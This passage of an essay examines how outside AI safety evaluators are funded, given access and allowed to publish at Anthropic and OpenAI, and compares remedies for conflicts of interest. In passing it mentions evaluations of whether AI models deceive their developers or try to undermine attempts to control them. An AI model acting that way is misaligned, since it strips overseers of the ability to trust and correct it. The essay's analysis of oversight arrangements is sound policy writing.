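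This arrangement still ties the evaluator to Anthropic, which pays for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that money for evaluators should come from a common pool or from governments, but that neither source existed yet. Accenture earns around $70 billion a year and would survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the staff at its subsidiary Faculty who do the evaluations may depend on Anthropic much more. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, yet the people who audited Enron were not independent of it.

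METR, by contrast, says on its website, in *Featured Research*, that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies pay for its work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026 METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could withstand losing any one company's goodwill, at least financially.

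On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as its risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. An officer whose superior had ignored her four bad test runs could therefore tell the METR team about them without leaking anything.

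Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's policy already set similar requirements for outside reviewers.

#### What the evaluators may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Other partners have fewer rights. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at that level. NDTV carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

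An assessment METR published on 5 November gives some idea of how this works in practice. METR began it before Amodei's pledge, under a separate agreement. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. They also found that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reported.

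In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. An employee with millions of dollars in unsold shares might have found it much harder to publish that conclusion then.

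According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could not see it. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same explanation. METR did at least list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

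In September, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. METR's November assessment only partly met this standard, because readers had to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

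#### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and will have some freedom to choose what it investigates. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although ITPro reported that Goodfire will also publish them.

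Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can examine only the models, periods and questions that the two organisations have agreed on. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that they can talk only to employees whom OpenAI selects. That would make it hard for them to hear from a safety officer who disagreed with her superior, because OpenAI could leave her off the list.

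OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners but said the terms fell short of the access Altman had promised. Judging by the published terms, he is right, since an employee does not normally need permission to ask a colleague a question.

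#### What outside employment leaves in place

The strongest criticism of embedded evaluators came just after Amodei's pledge. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

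The findings on Anthropic's risk report suggest that these friendships did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. But METR can't do this work without Anthropic's permission, so it has a reason to avoid a quarrel that would end the arrangement. If Anthropic released a model against METR's advice, METR could tell the public but would have no right to stop the release.

Evaluators may also hope for jobs at the companies they assess, as patent examiners hoped for jobs at law firms. OpenAI's rules for its evaluators include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Banning evaluators from joining a company for a year after assessing it would give them less reason to be lenient in the hope of a job, but it would also make evaluation less attractive to young researchers with few other possible employers.

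A common fund would weaken the remaining financial tie between evaluators and the companies they assess. Suppose six AI companies each paid $30 million a year into it, and a public body chose the evaluators and sent them to the companies. If each evaluator's pay and expenses came to $600,000 a year, the fund could support 300 evaluators. No company could choose a friendly team or stop paying a critical one. The companies could set up such a fund voluntarily, but one that disliked the results could leave unless a law required it to keep paying and to let the evaluators in.

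### Auditors in the White House accord and state bills

In September 2026, the main US AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", in Anthropic's words. OpenAI described this as a promise to accept independent assessments of its safety controls, and presented its November agreements as a way to keep it. Neither description specifies who should choose and pay the auditor, or how long an auditor must wait before taking a job at the company. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that picked a friendly auditor would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

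State laws could make the terms compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both address the independence of AI auditors. The 2025 version of the California bill would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude a dishonest auditor, but an honest one who wants next year's contract may still soften a report. To deal with that, a law would have to take the choice of auditor away from the company's executives, as Congress did for financial audits after Enron.

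The table shows how each remedy affects the four ties. The last row describes the outside evaluator's own position, because bringing one in does not change an employee's contract.

| Remedy | Equity stake | Control over share sales | Exit contracts | Reporting line and career | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched cash pay | Cut for new grants | Cut for new grants | Unchanged | Unchanged | Any AI company |
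| Sale on appointment | Cut if the company also converts unvested shares | Cut once she has sold | Unchanged | Unchanged | Any AI company, though a private one must find a buyer |
| Shares locked for years | Weaker for short delays only | Stronger at a private company | Unchanged | Unchanged | Any AI company |
| Bonus for safety results | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Stronger if her superior awards it | Any AI company |
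| Fixed term, with removal by independent directors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weaker | The board, or a regulator through a settlement |
| Guaranteed severance with no promise of silence | Weaker, if she keeps unvested shares | Unchanged | Cut | Weaker | Any AI company |
| Outside evaluator paid by another body | Cut | Cut | Limits on publication instead | Needs the company's permission for access, and may want a job there | AI companies together, or a legislature |
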